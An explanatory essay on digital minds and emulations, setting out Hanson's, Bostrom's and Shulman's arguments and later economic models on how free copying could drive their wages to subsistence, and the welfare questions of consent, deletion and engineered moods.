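# Freedom to copy and create digital minds, and the case for limiting their numbers

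## What are digital minds, and what would copying them involve?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and has interests that matter morally for its own sake. It could be a working model of a particular person's brain or an artificial design with no human original. Nobody has indisputably built one yet, but economists and philosophers have argued about the consequences of creating one since at least the 1990s. Most of the argument stems from the fact that anyone with a program and a spare computer can run another copy. Some of these writers conclude that societies would need lasting limits on the creation of minds, because numbers could otherwise grow until most minds lived in poverty or copies of one voter outvoted everybody else. Their opponents see such limits as a violation of reproductive freedom and doubt that any government could enforce them without becoming oppressive.

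### A lawyer and her copies

An *emulation*, which some writers call an "upload" or "em", is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To emulate a contract lawyer, an example from the economist Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), engineers would scan her brain in fine spatial and chemical detail. For each type of brain cell, they would write a mathematical model of how incoming signals change the cell's state and what signals it then sends. They would connect these models in the pattern shown by the scan and run them on a computer. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the program will respond to any input as the original brain would have, Hanson told io9 in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* The engineers would not need to understand how the lawyer thinks. Hanson compares this to porting software, where a programmer who knows the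 language can move an old program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

Hanson left open whether an emulation would feel anything. It would act as though it did, and he expected many people to believe it. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious. This bears on *moral status*, the property of mattering morally for one's own sake. Someone who smashes Ruth's car wrongs only Ruth, but someone who beats her dog also wrongs the dog. A digital mind has moral status by definition, so a chatbot that sounds hurt but has nothing at stake is not a digital mind.

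Suppose a technician reads out the state of Ruth's emulation and writes it into a second computer while the first keeps running. The second running instance is a *copy*. A stored backup that nobody runs is only a file and does not count as a copy. For an instant there are two identical Ruths, and philosophers disagree about whether they count morally as one or two. Then one takes a phone call that the other does not, and they begin to differ. Ruth's copies, and the copies they make, form her *lineage*.

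Each member of the lineage has an *upkeep*, the cost of keeping it running, which is mostly hardware and energy. Upkeep depends on speed, since Hanson estimates that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the hardware. A subsistence wage is one that only just covers upkeep. Economists call a population *Malthusian* if it keeps growing until average income falls to about that level, after Thomas Malthus, who thought human populations tend to do this. Hanson thinks free copying would quickly make the population of digital minds Malthusian.

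### Four different acts

People who argue about creating digital minds have more in mind than cases like Ruth's, where copying sounds like a private decision about her own life.

An emulated human may copy herself. In Hanson's example, someone else offers to pay for a copy of an emulated lawyer. The original keeps her spouse, job and paintings, while the copy starts with only her skills and memories. Hanson supposes that the lawyer has no particular wish for company of her own kind and considers only whether the copy would find its life worth living. If wages are high enough, she might say yes even if the copy had to borrow the money for its hardware and work off the debt. She makes this decision knowing from her own experience what kind of life the copy would have and what kind of person would live it.

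An artificial mind may also copy itself, but this case is less like human parenthood. Ruth wants money and leisure for herself, so two Ruths may compete for one client. An artificial mind might instead want the world to be a certain way, with a goal that makes no reference to itself. Bostrom and Shulman observe that copying such a mind produces a population with identical motives. Its members would have much less to compete over and could act together in a way that a thousand Ruths probably could not.

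A company or a state may make digital minds for profit or power. The maker's interests then differ from the mind's, and Bostrom and Shulman note that the maker may have none of a parent's instincts and sympathies. A firm might also have reason to erase a mind as soon as a better one came out. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that applying ordinary software practice to digital minds could lead to enormous numbers of short lives, each ending when the owner installs the newest version on the same machine. A state could mass-produce supporters for a cause.

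Some people also want digital minds as friends, or as inhabitants of a world they can watch. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) considers virtual companions, game characters, and what he calls simulants, which are minds that live out whole lives inside a simulated world for somebody's entertainment, art or research. No hobbyist would need to make many, but there are many hobbyists, they work at home, and some of them would be cruel. Bostrom and Shulman say that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment.

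These acts overlap. An employer who pays Ruth to copy herself comes close to manufacturing minds, especially if she cannot afford to refuse. Still, even if Ruth may do as she likes with her own mind, little follows about what a company may do with minds it designs, and a rule that suits a company's data centre might be intolerable in somebody's home.

### How copying differs from having a child

According to Hanson, an upload thinking of making a copy is like a person thinking of having a child. Both weigh what the newcomer will cost, how it will live, and how much they want somebody like themselves around. In other respects they are very different.

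The most obvious difference from human reproduction is speed. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a helpless infant, whereas copying software takes very little time once a machine is free. Shulman and Bostrom expect that population changes that would take humans several centuries could happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

A copy also skips childhood. Ruth's parents and teachers spent a couple of decades turning her into a lawyer, but her copy can start on a contract the day it begins to run. An economy therefore pays for training only once for each original and all its copies. Hanson told io9 that one could train a single good lawyer and then make a billion copies. Since buyers choose which lawyer to copy, the typical lawyer in such an economy would be as able as the best human one.

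Copies also differ from children in what they inherit. A child gets half its genes from each parent, picks up ideas from its friends and may grow up to reject everything its parents stood for. Ruth's copy begins with all of her values, including her attitude to copying. If Ruth is keen to make copies, every copy she makes will be keen at first too, while a colleague who dislikes the idea will make none. After a few rounds of copying, most emulated lawyers will descend from the keen ones, even though nobody has changed her mind. Copying would make this selection fast enough to keep up with economic and social change. Hanson thinks the same kind of selection acts on human values, but too slowly to keep up.

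A copy costs roughly as much as its hardware and the power to run it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that factories can keep building hardware for as long as the output of the minds on it pays for its manufacture. If Ruth and each of her copies made one new copy a month, her lineage would pass the present human population in 33 months. Shiller adopts an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith that matching the abilities of a human brain takes about 10<sup>15</sup> basic arithmetic operations a second, and he puts one year's output of leading AI chips, at the 2025 rate, at around 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second if every chip runs at full capacity. That is enough for ten million Ruths, and enough hardware for eight and a half billion would take some 850 years to produce at the same rate. Hardware production, rather than the act of copying, would therefore limit how fast her lineage grew.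 The 850-year figure is not a forecast, because production is growing fast and a detailed emulation could well need more than Carlsmith's figure.

### How near is this?

The first digital minds will probably not resemble Ruth. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025: 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those that could be benefited or harmed about as much as a typical human, or more.

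The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that anyone will ever create one. The median estimate for creation by 2025 was 4.5%, rising to 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of experience, but gave them only a 15% chance of coming first, compared with 50% for machine-learning systems of the kind companies already build. One respondent cited the Human Brain Project, a European effort that ran from 2013 to 2023, as an example of brain simulation falling short of its ambitions.

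As Caviola and Saad acknowledge, these numbers come mostly from people who already take the subject seriously. They report that most respondents had some connection with effective altruism, AI safety or the online forum LessWrong, where digital minds are a familiar topic. The differences between groups suggest how much this could affect the estimates. For 2040, the median was about 50% among digital-minds researchers and among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, too few for a firm conclusion, but a reader who trusts forecasters more than enthusiasts has some reason to lower the headline figures.

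Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then asked how long it would take for all digital minds together to have as much welfare capacity (capacity to be benefited or harmed) as a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. A minority expected centuries or more. These answers concern total welfare capacity rather than the number of digital minds, since one very fast or very sensitive mind could count for many humans. Respondents thought several things could slow this growth: shortages of chips, energy or capital; weak demand; caution among developers; public opposition; and governments banning the creation of minds or capping its rate.

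They also expected companies to make most of the digital minds in existence ten years after the first (a median share of 65%, with governments at 15%). They disagreed sharply about whether humans would make digital minds on purpose. One large group expected almost all to be created deliberately, and another expected almost none to be. Unintended creation would be hard to regulate, because a company that does not believe it is creating minds will not apply for permission to do so.

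In his January 2026 estimates, Shiller counts AI systems by observable traits rather than by whether they are conscious. He chose traits that make a system a natural candidate for moral concern, namely consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an environment, learning, and general intelligence. A system need not have all five. In one method, he adds up the likely demand for each type of product, such as virtual friends, robot pets, and artificial employees. In the other, he starts with the world's future stock of AI chips, guesses what fraction will run digital minds, and divides the computing power of that fraction by the amount one mind needs.

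| Year | Demand method, median | Demand method, mean | Chip method, moderate case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 2.5 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 2.3 billion |

The means are far above the medians because a few unlikely futures contain vast numbers of artificial workers or simulated people. Adding up the high-end estimates for every product gives 91 billion in 2050. The chip method is just as uncertain. Its moderate case assumes that 0.01% of computing power goes to digital minds and that each needs no more than a small language model does. This gives 2.3 billion minds in 2050, but the total falls to about three million if each mind needs as much computing power as Carlsmith estimates for a human brain.

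The same figures cast some doubt on the survey's fastest growth forecasts. A trillion minds of human-brain size would need 10<sup>27</sup> operations a second, roughly thirty times all the AI computing power in Shiller's moderate case for 2050. Getting there in ten years would require much better hardware than he assumes, much more efficient minds, or minds that each count for many humans. Several respondents did expect AI to speed up such advances.

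Shiller's demand method also leaves out reproduction by digital minds themselves, which is what makes copying contentious. It treats digital minds as products whose numbers depend on how many people want them. He expects few "free agents", AI systems that pursue their own goals without an assigned role, because few people have a reason to build them. He adds that without regulation some of them might reproduce, which could lead to very large numbers, and that his model does not capture this possibility.

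Researchers disagree about whether any existing AI system has moral status. Shiller thinks that current systems could have it only if most mainstream theories of morality or of the mind are mistaken, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way. Bostrom and Shulman argued in 2023 that many popular accounts of consciousness and moral status are consistent with some existing systems having a degree of both. If even one widely used model has moral status, companies have arguably already begun to copy digital minds for profit and on a large scale, while Ruth's emulation remains a thought experiment. Anyone arguing for limits therefore has to specify which of the four acts, if any, they would limit, who would impose the limits, and how long the limits would last.

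## Would free copying push digital minds down to subsistence wages?

Free copying would probably push the pay of most digital minds down to about what it costs to run them. This requires that copies can do one another's work and that a few capable minds are willing to make copies at that wage. Hanson described the mechanism in 1994, and most of it is ordinary supply and demand. It is less certain how long the fall would take and whether minds would keep agreeing to be copied as pay fell.

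### From one lawyer to a million

Suppose Ruth's emulation earns $100,000 a year as a contract lawyer and costs $1,000 a year to run, including hardware rent. An investor offers to pay for a copy, and Ruth decides that the copy would find life worth living on $5,000 a year, including upkeep. The copy could then pay the investor up to $95,000 a year and still be glad to exist, so Ruth agrees.

The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Each new lawyer adds to the supply of legal work, so fees fall and investors earn a little less. Ruth may like the company or resent the competition, which would shift her threshold somewhat, but she has no reason to stop until the wage gets near $5,000. Most of her colleagues might refuse to make copies at anything like that wage, but Ruth's copies will still take their clients. If her colleague Omar would settle for $2,000, his copies will take Ruth's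 clients in turn.

Hanson concludes that the wage for contract lawyers would quickly fall to near the lowest that any one capable emulation would accept, as long as there are too many willing emulations for them to conspire to keep wages up. Many of the original lawyers would then be out of work, even though there would be more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of one person.

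Wages would fall more slowly in trades that no emulation has been trained for. If the wage in such a trade is high enough to repay the cost of learning it, somebody will lend a copy the money to learn. Hanson grants that newcomers learn most jobs by watching co-workers, which takes time, and that a million copies of one person may run short of fresh ideas in creative work. He thinks sameness could even help in contract law, since a client who has dealt with one copy has a good idea of what the others are like.

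Hanson later told io9 that the wage in each type of job would be the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training one mind for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive minds to compete for the work. If it costs $500,000 to train a lawyer, that adds fifty cents to the lifetime cost of each of a million copies, but $50,000 to the cost of each of ten specialists in an obscure area of maritime law. The specialists would earn more than their upkeep, but the difference would go to whoever paid for the training. The wage would cover comforts only as part of the last term, if the minds best suited to the job wouldn't take it without them.

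The hardware cost of an hour's work also depends on how much of its time a mind spends working. Hanson points out that an emulation who works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per working hour as one who works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. He therefore expects most working emulations to be such short-lived copies, although some might instead retire and run very slowly, which is cheap. If he is right, short-lived copies could undercut a mind that wants time off, even if that mind's wage barely covers its upkeep.

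### Would minds refuse before wages reached the bottom?

Hanson describes two limits at which wages could stop falling. Wages reach a values limit if almost no capable, versatile emulation thinks a copy is worth making at the going wage. They reach a subsistence limit if a mind with any lower income would become so much less productive that it could not earn even that lower income. If typical human values stayed as they are, wages would reach the values limit first, because few people who would make productive emulations are willing to work for bare subsistence.

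He thinks selection would remove the values limit. As wages fell, the only minds still making copies would be those that value life even when it is hard, and their copies would start out with the same attitude. For example, if one of 1,000 lawyers will make copies at a wage the other 999 reject, and she and each of her copies make one copy a month, they will be half the profession after ten months and 99.9% after twenty. Investors would speed this up by looking for minds that can live on very little, since those minds are the most likely to repay a loan. This could happen even if nobody wanted descendants. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also argue that among competing families of AI systems, behaviour that leads to more replication becomes more common whether or not any system intends to reproduce.

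Hanson expects the most successful lineages of emulations in the long run to be those that get the highest return on everything they invest in, including skills and leisure as well as copies. The minds keenest on copying would not necessarily win. An emulation who makes copies simply because she likes having them around will have many descendants at first, but she will have spent money on copies that don't earn it back. Holidays would survive this competition only if they paid for themselves in better work.

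This part of the argument has the least evidence behind it. A copy who gladly accepted a debt at the start might resent it ten years later, and nobody knows how far the values of emulations would drift. Still, the argument needs only a few suitable people at the outset, and there are billions to choose from. A company that designs artificial minds could try to build in the willingness to accept the debt instead of searching for people who have it.

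In a hostile 2016 review for Econlib of Hanson's later book on emulations, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Caplan meant this as an objection, since Hanson had described emulations with recognisably human habits and politics. But it supports Hanson's case on wages, because the more freely employers can choose whom to copy, the less a typical person's reluctance to live on $1,000 a year matters.

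### A worked example

A simple production function shows how large the effects could be. Let output be

*Y* = *A* · *L*<sup>*a*</sup> · *R*<sup>1−*a*</sup>

where *L* is the number of workers, *R* is a resource whose quantity is fixed (land, say), *A* is the level of technology, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labour contributes. In a competitive market a worker's wage equals the extra output that one more worker would add, which here is *a* · *Y* / *L*. Workers as a group receive the share *a* of output and the owners of the resource receive the rest. As *L* grows, each worker has less of the resource to work with, and the wage falls in proportion to *L*<sup>1−*a*</sup>.

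In this example, *a* is 0.5, and a starting population of a million workers like Ruth make copies for as long as the wage exceeds the $1,000 upkeep.

| | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1 million | 10 billion |
| Wage per worker | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Total wages | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Resource owners' income | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Total output | $200 billion | $20 trillion |

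The wage has to fall 100-fold. When *a* is 0.5, the wage is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of workers, so the number of workers grows 10,000-fold. That takes a little over 13 doublings, or just over a year if the population doubles every month. Output, the resource owners' income and total wages all grow 100-fold, but the workers' wages all go to upkeep.

Bill Woolsey, a reader of Caplan's review, asked what all these workers would produce and for whom. Hanson replied in the comments that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for emulations means computers, energy, cooling and the like. In this example, those goods make up half of output. The resource owners can spend the other half on whatever they want.

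The wage falls to the upkeep level of $1,000 whatever the value of *a*, but *a* determines how much the population grows before that happens. If *a* is 0.25, so that the fixed resource matters more, the number of workers grows about 460-fold and output grows less than fivefold. If *a* is 0.75, the number of workers grows 100-million-fold and output grows a million-fold.

The example generously assumes that factories can supply any number of machines at the same price. Caplan thought growth would run into hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning rules to shortages of natural resources. If he is right and machines are scarce, a copy of Ruth could still earn $50,000 a year on a machine that cost very little to make, but there would be far more potential copies than machines to run them. Investors would bid up the rent until it took nearly all of the $50,000. The copy would live at subsistence from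 its first day, and the owners of machines would collect the money that goes to resource owners in the table. Slow hardware production would therefore keep the population small for a while, but the only minds it made richer would be those that owned their own machines.

### Why two centuries of rising wages do not settle the matter

The human population and living standards have both risen enormously since about 1800, which Malthus did not expect. Readers may reasonably ask why his argument should hold for software.

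*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) attributes the modern escape from subsistence incomes to humans' slow reproduction and maturation, and to desires that evolved in very different conditions and are badly suited to producing as many descendants as possible today. For example, a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, but few men do. As a result, economic growth has been able to outpace population growth, which is the only way average income can rise.

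The worked example shows how much the speed of reproduction matters. With *a* at 0.5, each doubling of the workforce cuts the wage by about 29%, and technology has to improve by 41% to offset that. This means an improvement of only 0.7% a year if the population takes fifty years to double, but 41% a month if it doubles every month. Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days or less, though the hardware would already have to exist.

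Given enough time, human preferences might also shift toward having more children. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and whose women have had nine children on average. If technology and social organisation stayed as they are now, he expects people with a strong desire for children, or a strong dislike of contraception, would eventually dominate the population. Bostrom (2009) adds that the Hutterites have kept growing even though many members leave.

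The prediction that population growth will push wages down to subsistence is shaky for humans, because society won't stay the same for the many generations the process needs, and many children from large families go on to have small ones. The prediction is stronger for emulations, because copying is faster and passes values on intact. The history of human wages since 1800 shows that technology can outpace slow population growth, so it is weak evidence about workers who can be copied.

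### Economic models of copyable labour

Economists have built models in which machines can do human work. Most treat the machines as equipment and are used to study what happens to human wages, so their implications for digital minds are indirect.

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson added machine workers to a standard growth model. Ordinary computers in the model make human labour more valuable, while intelligent machines replace it. He assumed that computer prices halve every two years. While intelligent machines are too expensive to employ, human wages rise along with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices. Annual growth jumps from 4.3% to 45%, and the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. If customers insist on human service in some jobs, perhaps for status, growth is slower and human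 wages can keep rising with the economy.

A machine worker in this model is no worse off as its wage falls, because the computer it runs on gets cheaper at the same rate. A human who has to buy food with that wage is worse off, unless she also owns capital. The model does not support the claim that minds would agree to be copied at low wages, because Hanson assumed that the machine population could grow as fast as demand required.

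More recent models differ mainly in whether anything besides computing power stays scarce. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) assumes that land does. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task, and adds it to a production function like the one above, with labour, capital and a fixed supply of land. Copying AGI then amounts to adding workers. Wages might fall in the short run because factories and railways take longer to build than computers, or rise for many years because AGI also speeds up invention.

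Barnett is pessimistic about wages in the long run because invention has limits. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When technology stops improving fast enough, scarce land and energy push wages down to the least that any worker can live on. For an AGI, this is roughly its energy bill, which may be much less than the cost of feeding a human. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These guesses do not come from the model.

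Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by assuming that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Computing power grows without limit in his model, and with enough of it AGI can do any job. A human's wage then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replicate her work. If replacing a therapist would take $80,000 of computing a year, she can earn up to $80,000. Total human wages never fall below their pre-AGI level, because workers could always withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. Restrepo acknowledges that this reasoning fails if production also needs other finite resources, since people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks AGI would limit the damage by helping to expand supplies of land and energy.

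Restrepo does not discuss AI systems as workers with interests of their own, but we can apply his rule to Ruth. Replicating her work takes the computing power needed to run one more Ruth, so her wage would be the rent on that computing power, which is her upkeep. Humans do well in his model to the extent that their work is expensive to reproduce, but a mind that anyone can copy lacks that protection. The disagreement between Barnett and Restrepo therefore matters very little for copies, though it matters a great deal for human workers.

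The same split between humans and copies appears in models where the two are imperfect substitutes. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI raises human wages if the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily employers can swap AI for people, is below about three. The paper's baseline value is two, so human wages rise even as labour's share of income shrinks. But copies of Ruth are interchangeable to an employer, so the elasticity between them is infinite. In a model of this kind, more copies can only lower her wage unless capital or technology also grows.

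*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) treats human and AGI labour as separate inputs to production. Its equations imply that adding AGI workers raises human wages and lowers AGI wages. The paper's conclusion that human wages go to zero once AGI has fully replaced human labour does not follow from its wage equation, in which human labour becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. That conclusion requires assuming that AGI has changed from a complement to human workers into a substitute for them.

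*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a reason that might not happen everywhere. Some physical tasks that people find easy, such as handling objects and moving around, take enormous amounts of computation, so it could make sense to leave them to humans for a long time. People would then be in the position of the resource owners in the worked example. Every extra digital lawyer or engineer would make human physical labor more valuable and lower the pay of other digital lawyers and engineers.

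*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds that if AI can be used to make more AI, growth doesn't level off once AI has spread through the rest of the economy, but wage inequality keeps widening. Korinek, in *The economics of transformative AI*, expects automation to raise human wages up to some threshold, after which they suddenly collapse. Good wages in an economy already full of AI would therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay good.

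### What might keep wages above upkeep?

The worked example assumes that extra workers can partly make up for a shortage of land or other resources. Some can't: a trial lawyer, for example, produces nothing without a courtroom. If workers make up for shortages less well than the formula implies, wages fall to the cost of upkeep sooner and with fewer minds. If they do so better, an extra worker's output may never fall below some floor, which could be well above the cost of making and running a machine. The population would then keep growing as fast as factories could make hardware. Meanwhile, copies would still bid against one another for machines, so most of the gain would go to the machines' owners.

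Cheaper upkeep would lift digital minds above subsistence only until the population caught up. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of estimates by a research group, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If upkeep fell 13-fold in the worked example, a wage of $1,000 would be comfortable. But new copies would also become worth creating, and wages would fall back to upkeep once the population had grown another 169-fold, which might take a while. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. These agents may well not be digital minds, but the gap between the estimates suggests that the population could depend heavily on the size of each mind.

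New resources would have a similar effect. If *R* doubles in the example, the number of workers can double before the wage falls back to where it was. Space contains a great deal of *R*, but Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light would acquire resources at a rate that grows only with the square of time. After ten times as long, it would be gaining a hundred times as much each year. A population grows a hundredfold in fewer than seven doublings, so with free copying it would catch up with resources unless something else held it back.

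A lineage could decide to restrict its own numbers. Hanson suggests that some would control copying centrally, much as a software company charges well above the cost of making one more copy of a program to recover its development costs. Suppose one lineage had a monopoly on the work in the example and wanted to maximize its total income after upkeep. It would stop at 2.5 billion workers, each earning $2,000, only twice upkeep, because each further copy would reduce the others' combined income by more than it earned after upkeep. A lineage whose customers had few alternatives could charge more, and one that cared about income per member rather than the total might make no copies at all. But any lineage that restricted its numbers would have to keep out every rival willing to work for less, and it would have no way to do that under free copying.

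A minimum wage would apply to every lineage at once. If the law set it at $10,000 in the example, employers would hire 100 million workers instead of 10 billion. Those with jobs would earn ten times their upkeep, but 99% of the minds that free copying would have produced would never exist, so the law would in effect limit population. Employers would also be tempted to break it, since running a hidden copy for $1,000 would save them $9,000 a year. Hanson told io9 that the incentive to hide copies would grow with the gap between the legal wage and the market wage, and that stopping it might take draconian enforcement. Places with high minimum wages would also be at a disadvantage against places without them.

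In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), Hanson said that the only way to keep wages far above the cost of making emulations would be to prevent the vast majority of them from existing. The bioethicist James Hughes favoured a basic income and strong regulation to slow the change. Redistribution would help the copies alive at the time, but the same arithmetic applies if copying stays free. Sharing out the resource owners' entire $10 trillion would double each worker's income to $2,000, and two more doublings of the population would bring it back to $1,000.

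## Would lives at subsistence be bad lives?

A low income would not by itself make a digital mind's life bad, because the same hardware can run a contented mind or a miserable one at about the same cost. The danger is that if investors pay for most copies, they will favour whatever state of mind earns the most, and nobody yet knows which state that is.

### What upkeep buys

A human on a subsistence wage is often hungry, and one illness can ruin her. For a copy of Ruth, $1,000 a year covers her machine and its power, and she doesn't need food. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind need not suffer from disease, ageing, pollution or bad weather, and that virtual goods tend to cost less than physical ones. A simulated office with a view of simulated Alps, for example, costs almost nothing. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book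 *Superintelligence*, Hanson said that emulations might have to work long hours to survive, but in surroundings that people today would call very luxurious.

Ruth's copy would be short of time instead. An hour in a simulated garden uses as much hardware as an hour of contract work but earns nothing towards the rent. She would also have no savings, so she could lose the machine after a bad month.

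Hanson defends such lives in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book on emulations. He reminds readers that almost all animals that ever lived, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence, and that a billion humans still do. He adds that poverty would hurt less where nearly everyone is poor, because it would not mark anyone as inferior. In his review for Econlib, Caplan quoted the reminder and asked whether a middle-class American parent would feel better on hearing that her child faced the same fate as almost every animal in history. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that calling a fact "worth remembering" is different from telling people not to worry.

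Caplan is right that a bad fate is no better for being common. The history supports Hanson's argument only if most of those earlier lives were worth living. According to survey data in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017), people who live in poverty now do not share the romantic view of it that some others hold. Past farmers may also have been further from the Malthusian limit than Hanson's comparison suggests. ACOUP's *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), a post on a history blog, notes that world population grew more or less continuously from the start of farming until industrialization, so it never quite reached that limit. In the worked example of free copying, emulations reach it in a little over a year. They would escape the farmers' hunger and disease, but would have less slack than the farmers did.

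Hanson's better argument, from his 1994 essay, is that as wages fell, selection would favour minds that value life even when it is hard. Unlike medieval peasants, who were not selected for liking peasant life, emulations at subsistence would therefore mostly be minds that were glad to exist.

This is a real difference from human poverty, but it leaves a gap. Ruth agrees to a copy before it has lived a day of the life in question, and a mind can be glad to exist and still spend most of its days in distress. (Whether a vast number of barely good lives could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones is a separate puzzle, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion.)

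### Minds that agree to anything

Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. But they also think consent does not reliably protect even minds as smart as human adults. A maker could engineer a mind to consent, or, if there is market demand for compliance, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself until its copies formed an enormous exploited underclass.

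Consent protects human workers partly because most people refuse bad terms. Suppose 9,999 out of 10,000 lawyers insist on a day off each week. A firm that offers no days off can hire only one lawyer, and must improve its terms to hire more. If the firm can copy the one who agreed, it can fill every post on the original terms. Each copy consents sincerely, and the other 9,999 lawyers lose their influence over working conditions.

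Caplan's prediction that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans is a more extreme version of this. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan to name any workers who were. In *The Future of Slavery*, a review of research on the economics of forced labour, he adds that docile people tend to be more neurotic, which makes them less productive, but also more agreeable, which helps in most jobs. This is decent evidence against a workforce with no personality, but much weaker evidence against Bostrom and Shulman's underclass, whose members could be brilliant and funny as long as they were compliant about pay and conditions.

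Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to give a mind particular motivations, but they want makers to aim for minds that will be glad to exist. They oppose making a mind whose life will probably be wretched, even if it would welcome that life. This does not rule out creating a worker who enjoys her work. If she has a complaint, it is about who gets the money. In the worked example, resource owners collect $10 trillion a year while ten billion workers keep nothing beyond their upkeep.

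### Is deletion a loss if a successor starts at once?

If digital workers earn only what they cost to run, copies of a lawyer can no longer cover their rent once a firm has trained a better one. In *Ems Like Alters?*, Hanson describes a labour market in which owners make millions of cheap copies of each trained emulation and evict them when their training becomes obsolete. He expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, and these would end even sooner, after a single task. Either way, a fully formed successor could start on the same machine immediately.

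Suppose a machine lasts seventy years. It could run one mind the whole time or seventy minds for a year each, with seventy years of experience either way. If only the total amount of good experience matters, replacing the minds makes no difference. Shulman and Bostrom give two reasons why it might. A mind that gets one year when it could have lived for decades is arguably greatly deprived, or treated unfairly if others live out long lives. And if death is bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts short, seventy deaths are worse than one. On either view, the successor's year does not benefit the mind it replaced.

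How much a mind loses also depends on what survives it. If a copy of Ruth starts at nine, drafts a contract and ends at five while the original carries on, eight hours of memories disappear. Hanson (1994) suggests that some people would see this as little worse than forgetting a party because they were too drunk. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one. The party comparison becomes less convincing the longer the copy lives, since after ten years she has friends and memories that no other Ruth shares. It does not apply when the successor is a different mind, as when a company replaces an old AI model with a new one.

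Hanson expects competition to favour minds that are relaxed about all this. "When life is cheap, death is cheap as well", he writes, giving the example of people with multiple personalities. Each "alter" seems to have its own beliefs, values and memories, yet he says clinicians routinely try to eliminate alters and the public accepts it. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* likewise argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group.

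These are predictions about what minds would accept, and acceptance doesn't show that deletion is harmless. Hanson's own list of things people in poor cultures have accepted includes genocide and mass slavery. Still, much of what makes death bad for humans is the dread of it and the plans it thwarts, and a mind that really does not care about continuing has neither.

Owners could often avoid deletion cheaply. Slower minds need less hardware, so a retired copy of Ruth running at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about $1 a year and experience about nine hours in that year. Storing her without running her would cost even less. She would experience nothing while stored, but somebody could restart her. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of some early AIs so that a later society can compensate them. The expense would matter mainly if owners made billions of copies for hour-long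 tasks, because even $1 a year would then be a lot to pay for each copy.

### Would misery pay?

*Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2017), an online excerpt from *Superintelligence*, argues that imagining oneself in Ruth's place is a poor way to judge how she would feel, because her owners could adjust her mood directly with the software equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. If they wanted the highest return on their investment, they would choose whichever mood made her most productive.

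Human happiness is some evidence about which mood makes workers most productive. People around the world rate their own happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, so moderate happiness was apparently useful to our ancestors, or at least did them little harm. Bostrom thinks this is weak evidence, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers on the savannah may not suit software in an office. Cheerfulness may have spread because it made people popular, by suggesting that they were healthy and had good prospects, rather than because it helped them work. The most productive attitude in most jobs might be an anxious determination to avoid mistakes. It might equally be joyful eagerness, in which case Bostrom thinks an economy of emulations could be close to paradise.

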